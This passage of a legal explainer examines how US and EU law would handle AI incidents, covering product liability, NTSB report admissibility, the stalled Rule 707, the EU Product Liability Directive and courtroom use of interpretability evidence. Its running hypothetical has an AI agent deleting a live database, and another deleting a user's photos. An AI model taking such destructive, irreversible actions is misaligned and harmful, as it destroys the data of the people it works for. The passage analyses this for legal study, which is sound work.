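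| Failure to warn | The developer gave inadequate warning of a foreseeable risk, and a proper warning would have prevented the loss | Very low |
| Inference from malfunction | Such events ordinarily happen because of a defect, and other causes do not explain this one | Low for the plaintiff, higher for a developer that blames another cause |
| Copyright infringement | The developer copied protected work, or the model's output reproduces it | Low for liability, possibly higher for damages |

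None of these claims requires proof of what the model "knew", because the model is not the defendant. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), for example, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzlement. The state judge ruled for OpenAI before trial, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent or knew the statement was false. The ruling concerned OpenAI's care and knowledge, so a probe showing that the model represented the statement as false would not obviously have changed it. Such a probe would matter a great deal if courts attributed an AI agent's state to the business that uses it, as they sometimes do with an employee's knowledge, but whether they will is unsettled.

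Inference from malfunction is probably the best route for someone who cannot find out why a machine failed. In litigation over Toyota cars that sped up unexpectedly, a federal judge in 2013 let a Georgia driver's claim go to a jury although her experts could not identify the software error responsible. In *Bookout v. Toyota*, tried in Oklahoma the same year, an expert who had studied the source code explained how a fault could open the throttle and leave no trace. He could not prove that this had happened in the car that crashed, but skid marks and other physical evidence helped connect the fault to the crash. The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation.

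An interpretability expert could play the same role by showing that an agent has a fault capable of producing the deletion. The other side's expert might use interpretability to suggest an innocent cause, since a court can draw the inference only if other explanations do not account for the event. The folder's name is a difficult case. The developer would call it the company's mistake, while the company would answer that an agent should not delete a database because of a label.

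Plaintiffs have also won without explaining a neural network's internals. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving a driver who had been using Autopilot. The plaintiffs' case concerned where Tesla let drivers use the system, how it monitored them and what it had told the public. As in the Tempe investigation, no one had to explain why the software failed to respond to an obstacle.

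Copyright liability mostly depends on simpler evidence than training-data attribution. The developer's records can show which books it copied, and a comparison of texts can show whether the output reproduces them. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), the evidence was that even prompts designed to extract books from Llama, Meta's language model, produced no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine German songs. It inferred this about the models' internals from outputs alone, because simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics.

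Attribution could matter more for damages. Under the US Copyright Act, an owner can recover the infringer's profits attributable to the infringement. Once the owner has proved the relevant revenue, the infringer has to prove what share of the profit came from other sources. A developer might use attribution scores to argue that one novel contributed almost nothing to a model trained on millions of texts. The developer would face all the objections to attributing an effect to a single document, and this time would bear the burden of proof.

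As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on testimony based on a probe, a circuit, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a training-data attribution score. Many AI cases settle or end on legal questions before experts testify. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the app could count as a product for the claims about its design. The parties later agreed to settle, so nobody tested any expert's explanation of the chatbot at trial. Lawyers also have little reason to pay for a contested explanation of a model's internals when company emails and safety tests are enough to support their claims.

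### Why a board's probable cause stays out of court

The company cannot avoid paying for an expert by reading the jury a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the accident. Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), no part of such a report may be admitted or used in a civil suit for damages over a matter the report mentions.

Without that statute, judges would probably admit many of these reports, because the hearsay rule has an exception for the findings of official investigations. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), a case about the crash of a Navy training plane, the Supreme Court held that the exception can cover an investigator's opinions as well as facts. The jury could therefore hear an opinion that pilot error was the most probable cause of the crash.

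There are good reasons to treat the board differently. It has no standard of proof, its members vote on the cause, and the companies that help gather facts cannot cross-examine the staff who write the analysis. If its conclusions decided lawsuits, those companies would send people to protect their legal position instead of engineers to find the fault. Jurors might also treat an official cause as the answer to the legal question. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, but it was not judging how a court should divide the blame.

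Under the board's regulations, the statutory bar applies to the board's own report, which states the probable cause, but not to its investigators' factual reports. The board does not object to the use of the factual reports, though a judge can still exclude one for another reason. The underlying logs, video and wreckage do not become secret because the board examined them. A plaintiff's expert in a case like Tempe could analyse the record of the car's changing classifications herself and reach the same conclusion as the board, but she could not support her opinion by telling the jury that the board agreed. Board employees may testify only to facts, and normally do so in a deposition before trial. The statute applies by its terms only to civil suits for damages, so it does not itself keep a report out of a criminal trial.

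No such bar protects investigations of most AI incidents. Anthropic's account of the Mythos 5 incident would be admissible against Anthropic, because the hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statements when its opponent offers them. Anthropic could not simply introduce the same account in its own defence. A separate rule prevents plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove fault, but many courts do not extend it to a company's analysis of what went wrong. Anthropic's statement that leaving out certain training exercises was probably a mistake could therefore become evidence of negligence.

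METR's reports are different because METR is neither a public office nor a party. An expert could rely on one if others in her field reasonably would, but she could not simply repeat its conclusions.

These rules give AI companies a reason to publish less, or to have lawyers commission the analysis so they can try to keep it confidential. If Congress created a board for AI incidents, it could copy the bar on conclusions and require the release of the factual record, including transcripts and a way to re-run the model. Injured people would still have to pay an expert to repeat the analysis, which could cost much more for a large model than for a car.

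### Machine output without an expert

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI tool, but it does not clearly apply when someone with no expertise repeats the tool's output. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in which a police officer testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. Bellin says no evidence rule squarely prevents this. In the database case, an employee could ask the agent why it had deleted the database and read its answer to the jury, although such answers can be unreliable.

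The federal committee tried to close this gap with a proposed Rule 707. Its first version applied Rule 702's reliability tests to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert, if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) reports two hearings and more than 70 written comments.

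In their comments, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Other commentators saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Commentators also disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it, since good validation tests might show that a tool is accurate even if nobody can explain how it works.

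The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires the party offering the output to give notice, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof. The explanatory note gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies that indicate a low error rate. Under the note, judges should also consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the opposing side has access to it.

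The committee then decided not to publish the new draft for comment. Furman reports that the committee wanted technology experts and others to examine the draft at its autumn meeting and help decide whether any rule was necessary. The committee above it took no action in June. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, describes in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed and how to make it workable.

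That symposium does not appear to have produced a published decision. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving slowly towards shelving the project because of concerns about the burden on lawyers, the speed of technical change and the difficulty of defining AI. Rule 707 is therefore not law, and a judge who wants to exclude the agent's explanation of itself needs another basis, such as the general rule that lets judges exclude evidence when the danger that it will mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value.

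### Would Rule 707 cover an NLA's text?

If the database expert testifies about an NLA's descriptions, Rule 702 applies to her and Rule 707 would not be needed. The new rule would matter if a technician ran the NLA, printed "the model has decided to ignore the warning", and offered the page as evidence without being able to say how often such sentences are false. A person would need to be an expert to give that opinion about the model, so the page meets Rule 707's condition that the evidence would be expert testimony if a witness gave it.

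The revised definition of artificial intelligence is better read as covering an NLA, because an NLA draws inferences from data, which the committee's note treats as part of what AI does. But the point is arguable. The definition, in wording that Congress adopted in 2020, covers a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A description of an activation is not obviously a decision or a recommendation, and it may not influence anything. The original phrase, "machine-generated", would clearly have covered such a description.

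An NLA's text would probably fail the rule's reliability tests. In the four NLAs Lek and colleagues checked, most claims were false or unsupported by the source text. Under the draft note, when nobody can explain how an AI system reached a result, the judge should usually find its reliability unproven unless validation studies show a low error rate and an expert explains the system's training. Nobody has shown such a rate for an NLA's claims about a model's reasoning.

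In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York judge learned that a damages expert had checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot and could not recall what he had asked it. Court staff put a simple investment question to Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different answers. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that the court should hold a hearing on its reliability before admitting it. An NLA can also give different descriptions of the same activation on different runs, so a lawyer should ask for all the runs rather than the one the other side chose to present.

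Rule 707 would not cover ordinary logs of what the agent did. A record that the agent issued a delete command at 3:14 a.m. is evidence of an event that a witness could report without being an expert.

### The European alternative

European law deals with the same difficulty by changing who has to explain the product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and counts software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so an agent released in November 2026 remains under the older rules. Developers often update agents, and courts will have to decide when an update amounts to a new product.

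The company with the deleted database could not use the directive, because only natural persons can claim and lost data count as damage only if they are not used for professional purposes. If a private user asks an agent to sort her family photographs and it deletes them, she has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court has to consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable uses and any ability it has to keep learning after release.

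Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the developer must disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. A court can limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also order the developer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, and a file of unlabelled activations would not meet that requirement. The directive does not specify whether a developer has to run new experiments on a model or let an outside expert do so. Activations from the incident may not exist until someone re-runs the model, so the developer could argue that they are not evidence it already has.

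The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose evidence as required, the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. A product that deletes photographs when asked to sort them looks like it has an obvious malfunction. If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

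A broader presumption covers technically complex cases in which the claimant, even after disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both. She then needs to show only that what she cannot prove is likely. This could help claimants a great deal, even if "likely" means only more probable than not, as in the American civil standard, because many European courts normally require the judge to be convinced, which is a higher standard.

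The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, so interpretability evidence might be more useful to defendants than to claimants in Europe. A developer might try to show that the agent deleted the photographs because the user had told it to remove duplicates. The developer would have the model, records and staff to investigate, but it would also have an interest in the result. National courts would judge such evidence by their own rules, often with the help of a court-appointed expert, and the *Daubert* factors would not bind them.

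Interpretability could also weaken one of the developer's defences. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. That would be hard to prove if researchers had already published a probe that detected the defect. The developer could answer that detection by a probe with many false alarms does not count as discovery.

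The law will differ between EU member states at first. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had fully put the directive into national law. Twelve other states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The Finnish and Swedish drafts used less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules. Finland also planned to keep excluding the defence based on undiscoverable defects, as the directive allows. If a state misses the deadline, claimants there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

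### One finding in two forums

Suppose investigators and a court receive the same finding about the company's database: "The folder's name probably caused the agent to treat the live database as a test copy and delete it." The re-runs with a renamed folder support the claim that the name caused the deletion, but the claim that the agent treated the database as a test copy rests on a probe that nobody has tried on clean models.

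Investigators can recommend clear folder names, a check of a database's contents before deletion, and human confirmation without deciding who was at fault for the name. In court, both sides could rely on the finding that the name mattered. The developer would argue that the company caused the loss by mislabelling its data, and the company would argue that the developer sold an agent that relied on a label instead of checking the data. The re-runs cannot settle this dispute because they do not show whether a reasonable developer would have made the agent check. The table assumes an American court and an investigating body that works like the NTSB.

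| | Safety investigation | Civil lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent another deletion | Decide whether the developer must pay, and how much |
| Burden | No side has to prove anything, and the wording conveys how sure the investigators are | The company must prove each element of its claim more likely than not; the developer usually has to prove the company's share of the fault |
| Admissibility | Investigators can use the re-runs and the probe, giving the probe less weight | The judge would probably admit the re-runs if they match the incident, and might exclude the probe or limit the expert to what it measured |
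| Required causal link | Any factor whose removal would make deletions rarer, including several at once | A legal wrong by the developer that caused this deletion, with the loss among its foreseeable risks |
| Consequence of error | The company may rename its folders and leave a more dangerous fault in place | The developer pays for a loss it did not wrongly cause, or the company bears one that it should not |
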